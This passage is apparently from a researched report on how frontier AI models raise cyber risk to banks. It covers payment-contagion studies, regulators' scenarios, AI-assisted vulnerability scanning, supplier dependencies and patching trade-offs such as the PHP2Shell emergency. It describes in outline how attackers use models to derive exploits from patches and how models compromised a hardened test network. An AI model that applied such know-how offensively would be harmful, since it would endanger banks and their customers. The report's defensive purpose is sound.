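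An attack on smaller banks could also impair a large one. On 9% of days, the economists found a group of banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, that would impair at least one of the largest banks if they stopped sending payments. When the economists included foreign banks' American branches of the same size, such a group existed on 72% of days. They also used supervisors' lists of banks' service providers to model the failure of one provider with several large and medium-sized clients. In that scenario, banks with 60% of all bank assets became impaired.

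They then let banks hold back payments when expected money failed to arrive. This raised the number of impaired banks only slightly, because hoarding protects some banks while it harms others. The main effect was on payments. Banks that had not been attacked withheld payments worth almost as much as the United States produces in a day, and the total of missing payments could exceed 2.5 times daily output.

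If the attacked bank sent no payments for five days, the combined shortage grew from $122 billion to about $1 trillion, roughly a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. The baseline assumes that the Federal Reserve does nothing, though it could create that much money. It also assumes that supervisors don't relax their rules on how much cash banks must hold, and that the attacked bank can't send any payments by other means. These three assumptions make the results worse than a well-managed outage would be. However, the study leaves out about half of Fedwire's participants, which send a quarter of the payments, and assumes that they carry on as usual, which makes the results look milder.

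Lending also helps only with a shortage of cash. If the attacked bank's records were permanently lost, some of the missing payments might never arrive and would become losses. The worst-affected 5% of impaired banks would lose at least 37% of their core capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The paper suggests that the authorities might have to close banks for a time after an attack on records, because lending cannot establish who owns what.

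### The European Systemic Risk Board's three scenarios

The New York study starts from an attack that has already succeeded. In July 2026 the ESRB described three scenarios in which attackers with frontier models might succeed, causing very different kinds of damage.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups use capable models to steal from small and medium-sized banks, investment firms and crypto companies, which have weaker defences and money that is easy to move. Several crypto companies go bankrupt, but the authorities have to wind up only one bank. The damage spreads as customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones in case theirs is attacked next. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives out more money. Payments keep working throughout. The scenario assumes that criminals can buy models that European banks have no authorised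 way to use, and that the EU does not respond jointly.

In the espionage scenario, only a few powerful states continue to have access to the best models. Within three months, their intelligence services have gained hidden access to most large European banks and financial authorities. Technicians at the banks notice oddities but dismiss them as noise. The European Central Bank and several national central banks see more attacks but believe none has succeeded. The intruders pass business secrets to foreign competitors without damaging any systems, and European banks slowly lose market share. This scenario requires the intruders to stay hidden for a very long time and the EU to fail to obtain equivalent models for its own defence.

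The third story ends in a breakdown of core services. A hostile state with good but not leading cyber abilities gets hold of a complete frontier model. Intelligence agencies expect it to attack the defence industry, energy and water, but the state quietly enters payment, clearing and settlement systems. When it fears that the model will leak anyway, it attacks all these systems at once, floods the public with false information and hands the model to criminals and activists, who join in. Backup arrangements can't cope with so many simultaneous failures.

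The ESRB attaches no likelihood to these scenarios and presents them as an aid to discussion, but some would be harder to bring about than others. The thefts require little more than criminals already do, with better tools. Parts of the espionage scenario also have precedents. Eisenbach and colleagues mention intruders who hid for long periods inside Mexico's Bancomext and the Bank of Chile before they tried to steal. The coordinated attack requires the agencies to misread the threat, the operators to miss the intruders in several systems, and the backups to fail together.

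All three stories also assume that European defenders have no models comparable to the attackers'. The ESRB's data end on 1 June, just before models of this class went on general sale. European banks may now be better equipped than the stories assume, although safeguards limit what the public versions can be used for.

### What the IMF, the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board concluded

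Adrian and colleagues wrote in June that AI endangers finance mainly by letting attackers use familiar methods faster and against many more targets. This matters most where the targets have something in common. They separate two kinds of common exposure that are easy to confuse. The first is shared software, such as a popular operating system, where a flaw endangers banks that share nothing else. The second is a shared supplier, such as a cloud company, whose outage stops its clients even if its software has no flaw.

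Banks left to themselves will tend to spend too little on defence, because a bank that stops paying harms others but bears only part of the cost. Poorer countries are more exposed because their banks run much the same software as banks elsewhere, but with fewer specialists and less access to AI for defence. They also rely more on small vendors that are slow to issue patches. Software written for a single bank offers some protection, because AI is less effective against unfamiliar systems.

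The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, describes three scenarios, which depend on how fast the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms adapt. In the best case, the models improve slowly, access stays limited and defenders keep ahead. Even then, firms are under constant strain because faster patching causes outages, and they come to depend on a handful of AI companies. In the middle case, the largest banks defend themselves well, but trouble at a small shared supplier or a telecoms company stops several of them at once. In the worst case, the models improve fast, attackers get them early and firms fall behind. Known flaws then pile up unrepaired across the industry, and attackers can use the same ones against many firms in payments, trading, clearing and settlement.

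The Bank of England's best case depended partly on models not rapidly gaining further ability to attack. That condition had failed by December, after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network. The November edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reflects the change, calling cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability" and noting that AI is tying firms together more closely through common technologies and providers. The evidence now points towards the middle case, since the worst case also requires firms to fall behind on repairs and nobody has yet shown that they have.

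In his August letter to the G20 governments, written for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), Bailey told firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin reports. He also told them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. He asked governments for safeguards on how developers release their models, which no bank can provide. In its summary, the FSB (2026) says only that frontier AI "may" change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and that this "could" undermine confidence across markets.

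Agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if their assessments were fully independent. Bailey heads both the Bank of England and the FSB, and the phrase about speed, scale and economics also appears in the Bank's July report. That report cites the IMF on shared suppliers. The ESRB, the IMF and the Bank all draw on AISI's tests, so although they reasoned separately about finance, they had largely the same information about the models.

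### The case against the alarm

A sceptic can point to many predicted catastrophes that did not occur. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank did not bring down any other bank. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused no financial crisis, although estimates quoted by the ESRB put its cost to the 500 largest American companies at more than $5 billion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed offices and communication lines in lower Manhattan and left banks there unable to coordinate their payments, but the system still recovered.

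Most attackers also have a reason to keep the financial system running, because thieves need working payments to get the money out. According to the IBM figures, criminals after money were responsible for 67% of the malicious breaches in 2020 whose source was known, and states and politically motivated hackers were responsible for the rest.

Nobody has estimated how likely a cyber attack is to succeed and spread through the financial system. The ESRB declines to, the Bank of England gives no odds for its three cases, and the New York study assumes the attack succeeds. In the Bank's survey of financial firms in the first half of 2026, 82% named a cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the British financial system, and 26% called it the biggest. The survey measures how worried people in the industry are, and they answered before the latest models appeared. Officials also have a reason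 to sound worried, since the public will forgive a false alarm more readily than a failure to warn.

The ESRB argues that past attacks stayed local because they seldom succeeded, rarely overlapped and cost too much to coordinate against many firms at once, and that cheaper and more capable models are now weakening all three protections. This is a good reason not to take comfort from the past, but it doesn't show that a wider crisis is likely.

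The point about motive holds for thieves but is less reassuring about other attackers. If a third of known attackers were not after money when attacks required scarce experts, more people like them will be able to attack as AI makes it easier. Criminals can also cause a stoppage they did not intend, as Finastra's attackers presumably did.

Nobody has been able to estimate how likely a system-wide cyber crisis is, because statisticians estimate rare events from past ones and no such crisis has happened. A bank can still prepare for a severe but plausible case without knowing how often to expect it, as it does for a deep recession. But the sceptics are right that this does not show how much to spend. Rehearsing the loss of a shared supplier is cheap and would also help in an ordinary outage such as CrowdStrike's. The Bank of England is also considering whether some critical services need a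 separate stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service after a disaster. That would cost far more, and the case for it depends much more on how likely a crisis is.

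## Finding and ranking the systems that must be protected

Defence inside a bank begins with a list of its *critical operations*, the services whose failure would harm customers or threaten the bank's survival or the financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, expects banks to identify these operations and map what each one depends on, according to *When machines attack*. Starting from services works better than starting from machines, because a list of machines doesn't show which ones could stop a payment if they failed.

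### From one payment service to a ranked list

To map a service such as same-day corporate payments, which firms use to pay wages and suppliers, the bank's staff follow one real payment from the customer's screen to the central bank. They list every application it passes through, the servers those applications run on, the accounts that can change them, the open-source components inside them and the outside suppliers involved. They then ask what each of these needs to work. The ledger, for example, depends on the directory that checks administrators' passwords.

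Next they mark everything an outsider can reach from the internet. The European Central Bank told banks in July to start with equipment at the edge of the network, such as firewalls and gateways, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Vom EZB-Brief zum Engineering-Backlog* (2026).

The table shows example scores for the systems of a hypothetical bank. Each score is harm multiplied by exposure. A harm grade of 5 means an intruder who controls the system could send false payments or alter balances. A grade of 4 means the intruder could stop all payments or get into the internal network. Exposure runs from 1, for a system that only a few dedicated machines can reach, to 5, for one that anyone on the internet can reach.

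| What same-day payments depend on | Who supplies it | Harm | Exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website where firms enter payments | The bank's developers, with open-source components | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Gateway through which staff log in from home | Network equipment maker | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Old file-transfer server | A software company that no longer updates it | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Directory of users and administrators | Large software company | 5 | 3 | 15 |
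| Sanctions screening | Specialist firm, running in a cloud | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Connection to SWIFT and T2 | SWIFT and the bank's own team | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Core ledger | Mainframe manufacturer and the bank's developers | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Only two customers still use the file-transfer server. The bank can move them to the website and switch the server off, which removes the risk for good and leaves one fewer machine to patch. The bank can also remove unused accounts, test systems and remote connections for former suppliers.

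Staff can easily get this ranking wrong. If they asked only what would happen if the gateway stopped working, they might grade its harm at 2, since employees could work from the office instead, and its score would drop from 20 to 10. The ledger's low score is right only as long as office computers can't reach it. If a forgotten connection raised its exposure from 1 to 3, its score would triple. Multiplying two rough grades is also a crude method. The ranking helps a bank decide where to look first, but a low score is no reason to leave a system unprotected.

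### Why inventories go wrong

An inventory starts to go out of date as soon as staff finish it. A developer can start a cloud server in minutes and forget about it, a supplier's update can add new components, and an employee's account may stay active after the employee leaves.

An outdated list contributed to the 2017 data breach at the American credit bureau Equifax. In March of that year, the company learned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component for websites, and told staff to patch it within 48 hours. The warning did not reach the people responsible for the affected website because the mailing list was out of date, and a network scan missed the flaw. Intruders got in through that website in May and took data on about 147 million people.

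A bank can catch such gaps by comparing its inventory with records kept for other purposes, such as cloud bills, which show the servers it pays for, and with network scans, which show the machines that respond. Staff then have to find an owner for anything missing from the inventory or switch it off. The IT Finanzmagazin article recommends searching continuously instead of once a quarter. Its author works for a company that sells security software, but the advice makes sense because an attacker can use a model to scan at any hour.

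### How AI models search a bank's code and settings

Once a bank knows which programs matter most, it can have an AI model look for flaws in them. The most detailed public description of this is *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic. Cloudflare says it ran the AI model Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories.

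Cloudflare first tried asking an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a whole program. In a program of 100,000 lines, such an agent could usefully examine perhaps a tenth of a percent before it ran out of working memory. Cloudflare therefore split the work among many agents. One reads the code and writes a guide to it, including where data from outsiders enters. About fifty others then search at the same time, each for one type of flaw in one place, and test suspected flaws in an isolated workspace.

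A separate agent with different instructions then tries to disprove each report, but cannot add its own. Cloudflare found that this removed far more mistakes than telling a single agent to be careful. Other agents merge duplicate reports and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare considers this last check the most important, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is much less urgent.

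A bank can have a model search copies of its firewall rules, cloud permissions and lists of who may log in where. The model might find, for example, that a screening company's maintenance account can also log in to the ledger's backup server. Staff can confirm this by trying the login on a test copy of the server. The model only needs to read these files, so it should not be able to change anything. The bank must guard the copies well because they would show an intruder which accounts can reach which systems.

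People still have to decide what to do with a confirmed flaw. The developers who know the program judge how serious it is and how to fix it, and the manager responsible for the payment service decides whether the fix can wait. Leaving the fix to the model is risky. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else.

False reports take up the time of the people who must check them. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service that leaves the checking to the volunteers who maintain the software. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports. They found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. By contrast, the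 outside security firms that review other findings for Anthropic confirm about 94% of them.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 reports and an engineer needs two hours to check each one. If 94% are right, the bank would spend 120 hours, or three working weeks, on false reports. At curl's rate it would spend 1,520 hours, most of a working year. Curl's rate comes from only 25 reports. Developers have also searched curl's code for years, so a bank's neglected programs would probably yield more real flaws.

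### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

By 22 May, the partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found about 2,000 flaws of all severities, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

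Better figures are available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

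The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. These totals leave out most of what the models flagged. By November the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without that review, so some of them may be false.

The 94% confirmation rate is less informative than it seems because it covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The models also rate flaws as more serious than they are. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious and confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as serious, so a bank that relied on the model's ratings would treat too many flaws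 as urgent.

Critics think the effort has achieved little. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected in the spring that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In November, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the number on the company's dashboard. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

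The critics are right about the backlog, but VulnCheck seems to misread the more than 1,600 duplicates it counts. It takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic uses the label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. The low number of attacks also doesn't prove that the flaws were harmless, because Anthropic keeps most of the flaws secret until maintainers have had time to fix them.

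Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that 271 of the April fixes were in one release checked with that model, and rates 180 of those flaws as high-severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

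The number of fixes has remained high. Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security patches (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). But comparing counts of catalogue numbers over time would be misleading, because Mozilla used to group many internally found flaws under one number and now publishes each separately (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

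A bank can expect results like Mozilla's only for programs that its own developers maintain, and only if it has enough developers. It can start without access to the most restricted models. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, within three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product.

### Suppliers, and the suppliers behind them

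Much of a bank's software belongs to *third-party providers*, outside firms that its services depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Banks must mark which contracts support critical or important functions and, for those, name the subcontractors the service really depends on. Supervisors collect the registers, so they can see when many banks rely on the same company.

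The bank knows its direct suppliers from its own contracts, but it has to rely on them for information about everyone further down the chain. Suppose the bank keeps a second screening company in case the first one fails. The first rents its servers directly from a large cloud company, and the second rents from a local reseller that uses the same cloud company's data centre. If the second supplier names only the reseller, the register lists the two services as independent, although they would fail together. To find this out, the bank has to ask both suppliers which data centres they use, and then test whether payments continue when a shared one is unavailable.

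A register of contracts also misses software that arrives without a contract of its own. In October 2026, a flaw in Brotli, an open-source data-compression program, led to updates of Microsoft's PowerShell and .NET and of the Windows version of PHP, a programming language for websites, according to headlines in Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). A bank with these products might never have seen Brotli named in a contract. American officials warned that attackers were already using the Brotli flaw. In the same month, flaws named PHP2Shell and HTTP2Shell were found to affect Palo Alto Networks' firewall software.

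A software component list, often called a software bill of materials, helps with part of this problem by recording the components inside a product and their versions. A bank that holds these lists for all its products can search them for Brotli in minutes instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies. However, a list goes out of date with each new version of the product, and it may leave out components nested inside other components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to draw up lists from December 2027, but these need to cover only the top-level components. A list also doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flawed component.

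Some banks have started to look further down their supply chains. In May, ING, the largest Dutch bank, was reviewing its dependence on outside suppliers and their software, according to S&P Global (2026).

The contract determines what a bank can demand from a supplier. DORA requires contracts to cover help during incidents and, for critical functions, audit rights and warnings of problems that could affect the service. It sets no deadline for repairing a flaw, so the bank has to negotiate one. The bank could also ask a supplier to report within 24 hours that attackers are using a flaw in its product, to provide a fix or temporary workaround within an agreed number of days, and to send a new component list with every version. It could ask for permission to examine the product with an AI model, which some software licences forbid. A small bank has little chance of getting such terms from a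 company the size of Microsoft, and may have to accept the standard contract or find another product.

Even a willing supplier may not be able to meet a short deadline if the flaw is in an open-source component. The volunteers who maintain these components have no contract with anyone. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. A bank that depends on such a component can offer the volunteers money or a finished patch. But every other user would share the benefit, so Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to spend too little on shared code unless they coordinate the work.

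## Patching faster without causing outages

When a patch is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then use it against banks that haven't installed the patch. Writing a working attack this way used to take skilled people days or weeks. AI models can do it in hours, so banks have to install patches sooner, with less time to check that the new code won't stop payments.

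### From discovery to installation

Someone who finds a flaw normally tells only the software's maker while the maker writes a patch. By custom the maker has a fixed period to do this, often as long as 90 days for severe flaws, according to the ESRB. The maker then releases the patch with a public notice. Staff at each bank read the notice, use the inventory to find which machines run the software, test the patch on a copy of the system and install it. Attackers read the same notice, compare the patched and unpatched versions to find the flaw, write an exploit and adapt it to the organisations they want to attack.

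Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. When thousands of people can run a strong model over the same code, someone else is more likely to find the flaw within the 90-day disclosure period. That is a reason to shorten the period, but doing so gives the software maker less time to write a patch that works.

Some software makers need far less than 90 days to fix a flaw. In April, cPanel, whose software manages web servers, published corrected versions about 28 hours after confirming a flaw. It sent its full email to partners and direct customers almost 23 hours later. In that gap, an attacker watching for new versions could have started work on an attack, while some customers may not have known there was an update to install.

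The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a firm can't install a patch before attackers are able to exploit the flaw. If a bank needs 72 hours to test and install a patch, and an attacker needs 10 hours to turn the same patch into an exploit, the bank is exposed for 62 hours. If the bank halves its time to 36 hours, it is still exposed for 26. Faster patching shortens the exposure but can't remove it, so the bank needs other protection during those hours.

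### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, went through this whole cycle in 2026. Security researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. This year a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and that months of private work followed to get corrected versions to the largest hosting companies before the public release on 21 October.

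The flaws did not stay completely secret until the patches came out. According to company statements collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to use them against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the release, and could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. On the day of the release, Amazon found exploit code from about 02:00 UTC, twelve hours before the patches. Security companies advised website owners to consider going offline until they could update. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

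The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. Whittaker credits the private preparation and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. According to one explanation that Tsai quotes, an attack must reach the same slot on the server repeatedly, which works on a quiet test machine but often fails on a busy website. But the security company Dream found traces of a campaign that had combined the PHP flaws with another one to take full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government.

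Banks keep lists of flaws that they have decided not to fix because they judged that nobody could exploit them. PHP's developers made the same judgement in 2024, and it was wrong two years later. A bank should therefore have a current AI model recheck its list, starting with flaws in systems that face the internet.

The emergency also continued after the first patches. In *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 26 October that another flaw could let an attacker run programs on a server. This flaw got no emergency patch, so each user had to decide whether to wait or protect its servers another way.

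### How fast attackers and defenders work

Microsoft puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw to a usable attack at under 24 hours (Blake, 2026, *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*). That figure can only cover flaws that somebody wrote an exploit for, and many flaws never get one. An exploit also has to reach a bank before it can do harm there. But other observers see the same trend. Google reported in November that criminals use language models to work out from patches which flaws they fix (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). British regulators gave firms a similar warning that month (Financial News, 2026, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*).

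Defenders are much slower. The best-known figures come from an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. The 2026 edition examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already exploited by attackers. They fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. That overstates how long the typical machine stays vulnerable, because a firm may fix its most exposed machines in the first week and take another five weeks to reach the last one.

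The same Verizon study found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so firms were already falling behind before the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws. The data cover every kind of organisation, and a large bank probably patches faster than most.

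Firms may not have become any worse at repairs. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, notes that the median organisation in Verizon's data faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. If 100 flaws became 150 and the repaired share fell from 38% to 26%, repairs went from 38 to 39. This is only a rough check, because it mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that firms repaired about as many flaws as before while the number needing repair grew by half.

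### A queue that grows by one a day

The number of critical flaws made public each day has since roughly doubled, from about 10 to almost 20. The second figure comes from Aldasoro and colleagues and is based on only seven weeks of data.

Suppose the number of critical flaws made public rises from 10 a day to 20, that 15% of them affect software a bank uses, and that the bank can safely install two patches a day. At 10 a day, an average of 1.5 flaws affect the bank, so it keeps up with a quarter of its capacity to spare. At 20 a day, three affect it, so the queue grows by one a day and 90 flaws are waiting after 90 days.

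If staff patch flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw that arrives on day 90 has 90 others ahead of it and waits 45 days. Suppose also that a third of the flaws are urgent because they affect systems that outsiders can reach or that can send money. The bank could double its capacity to four patches a day, or keep its current capacity and always patch the urgent flaws first.

| Policy over 90 days | Patches installed | Flaws waiting | Urgent flaws waiting |
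|---|---|---|---|
| Two a day, in order of arrival | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Up to four a day, in order of arrival | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Two a day, urgent flaws first | 180 | 90 | 0 |

A bank should start with better ranking because it costs little and immediately removes the most dangerous part of the queue. But it leaves 90 flaws open, and that number keeps growing. It also depends on staff judging urgency correctly. If they misjudge one in ten of the 90 urgent flaws that arrive over the period, nine will end up in the slow queue.

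Doubling capacity solves the problem for longer but takes time, because the bank has to hire engineers, build more test systems and find more hours when it can safely interrupt a service. The bank's third option is to retire duplicate and little-used products until only 10% of new flaws affect it. Two flaws would then arrive each day, and the queue would stop growing without extra staff.

Whether the bank should hire temporary or permanent staff depends on how long the surge lasts. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace of repairs at Firefox will stay high or fall again once developers have fixed the old flaws. If the rate in the example dropped back to 10 a day after three months, the bank could install only half a patch a day more than arrived, and would need another 180 days to clear the 90 that were waiting. Temporary staff would make sense in that case, but the bank needs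 permanent staff if the higher rate lasts.

Real queues are less regular than the one in the example. One update often fixes dozens of flaws, which makes the work easier, but a single flaw may require changes on thousands of machines. Flaws also arrive in bursts. Less than four weeks after the PHP release, CISA urged organisations to install an update for Java, a language that many large companies use for their main programs. The update fixed another flaw that Calif had used AI to help find.

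### Speed, testing and ranking

The ESRB lists the trade-offs that banks face when serious flaws arrive faster than staff can assess them one by one. A bank that patches quickly risks destabilising its systems. If it tests patches first, known flaws stay open in the meantime. If it ranks flaws and repairs the worst, the lesser ones stay open for a long time, and an attacker may be able to combine several into a serious attack. If it switches to an approach that doesn't handle flaws one by one, it may not repair severe flaws fast enough.

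How long to test a patch before installing it depends on the system. Suppose a hypothetical bank can install a patch tonight with a 5% chance of causing an outage, or test it for three days and cut that chance to 1%. On the website where firms enter payments, each day without the patch carries a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost €50 million, and an outage would cost €4 million. The core ledger is much harder to reach, so the daily chance of a break-in is only 0.01%, but a break-in would cost €500 million and an outage €40 million.

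| | Payments website | Core ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting three days | 3 × 2% × €50m = €3m | 3 × 0.01% × €500m = €150,000 |
| Expected saving from the tests | 4% × €4m = €160,000 | 4% × €40m = €1.6m |
| Cheaper choice | Install tonight | Test first |

A single deadline for all critical patches would therefore be wrong for one of the two systems. No bank knows these chances precisely, but it can work out how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the decision. For the ledger, the decision would change if the daily chance of a break-in exceeded about 0.1%, ten times the assumed figure. That could easily happen if an intruder were already inside the office network, so a bank that suspects an intrusion should patch the ledger sooner.

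AI is "not quite as good" at repairing flaws as at exploiting them, Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues. The law requires banks to test and document changes because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack, but the ESRB says these duties can slow down urgent defences.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers a small file that described new signs to look for. The file made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start up to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

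CrowdStrike has published a detailed analysis of the cause. The file shows what can go wrong when a supplier sends any change to everyone at once, even though it did not patch a flaw. Some customers had set their machines to receive new versions of the software only after others had tried them, but that setting did not cover this kind of file. CrowdStrike has since started to send such files out in stages. A bank should ask every supplier of self-updating software whether the bank can delay all changes or only some.

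### The outages of November 2026

Far less is public about the successive outages in November 2026. On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble withdrawing money, accessing their accounts and completing payments (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage*). The bank resolved the problem within hours. Its spokesman blamed a software bug in a hardware system on the bank's own premises and said the problem was not "cyber-related" (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*).

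The problem also affected customers of other banks. Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services worked, as did Zelle, the network Americans use to send each other money, but payments to and from Chase were slow. JPMorgan Chase called this a problem of one bank and not of the system, which was true only of the cause.

The bank has not said whether a recent patch or other change introduced the bug, so its outage is not evidence that hurried patching stops payments. The causes given for the other outages vary. Microsoft traced the failure of its email and office services that month to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. It said AI had not caused the outage, but did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

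Officials have linked only one of these outages to the race to patch. The National Security Agency said that an internal network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert. Both accounts could be true, since agencies often install patches during maintenance. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

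### Ways to install patches faster with less risk

An emergency window is a time outside the normal schedule when named people may install a critical patch without waiting for the usual approvals. Banks typically make changes at night or at weekends, perhaps once a month for important systems, which is too slow for a flaw that attackers can use within a day. The window works only if the bank has agreed beforehand who decides, who installs the patch and who checks that payments still go through. The drawbacks are shorter tests and tired staff. Instant payments also run day and night, so some services have no quiet period for installing patches.

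Staged roll-out limits the damage from a bad patch. A bank with 5,000 office computers can update 50 of them, watch for an hour, update another 500 and then do the rest. A patch that crashes every machine it's installed on would then disable 50 computers instead of 5,000. The other 4,950 stay open to attack a little longer, but that risk is usually worth taking for machines that outsiders can't reach directly. Staged roll-out won't catch a defect that takes months to appear, as Microsoft's did.

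Before each stage, the bank should also make sure it can roll back, meaning return to the old version. This is simple for a web server that the bank can replace with a saved copy. It is much harder for a ledger, because by the time someone notices a fault, the new version may have recorded thousands of payments in a format that the old one can't read. Rolling back also restores the flaw that the patch fixed, so the bank needs another defence ready first.

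Temporary shielding can provide that defence. Staff leave the program's code unchanged and either put a rule in front of it that blocks requests resembling the attack or switch off the feature that contains the flaw. They can do this within hours and undo it in minutes. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by the security company Wordfence, reports that when WordPress, a program that runs many websites, patched a critical flaw on 17 July, Wordfence gave paying customers a blocking rule the same day. Users of its free version had to wait until 16 August. WordPress also switched on forced automatic updates for affected versions. This is the fastest method, but users can't choose when the update is installed.

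Attackers may find a variant that gets past the rule, and the rule may block legitimate customers. During the PHP emergency, one suggested stopgap blocked a common type of web request used for file uploads. At a bank, that could have stopped firms from uploading their payroll files. Tsai records that one of PHP's developers said the patch was the only real remedy. A shield should therefore have an expiry date, so that staff don't treat it as a repair.

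Isolation may be the only choice for old systems. If a supplier no longer issues patches for a file-transfer server and the bank still needs it, staff can cut every connection except the two or three that the service uses and send those through a machine that inspects the traffic. The bank can do this once instead of assessing each new flaw in the server. But the flaws remain, and one forgotten connection can undo the protection, so the bank should treat isolation as a temporary measure while it replaces the server.

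Sometimes the safest course is to switch a service off. Many website owners did so in October while they waited for the PHP patches or installed them. Planned downtime lets a bank warn customers, choose the hour and finish urgent payments first, which it can't do when an attacker causes the outage. A bank might close its business website for four hours on a quiet afternoon and still send out wages that evening. It can't switch off a settlement connection as readily, because other banks depend on its payments. And if it closed the website for every alarm, with three critical flaws a day, the site would rarely be open and customers would lose patience.

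These methods work best together. On the day of a release like PHP's, a bank could shield its public websites in the first hour and close any it can't shield. It could then patch one server of each kind in an emergency window, check that payments go through, and patch the rest in stages. It can finish full tests before patching the ledger, as long as nobody outside can reach it.

### Counting protected systems instead of installed patches

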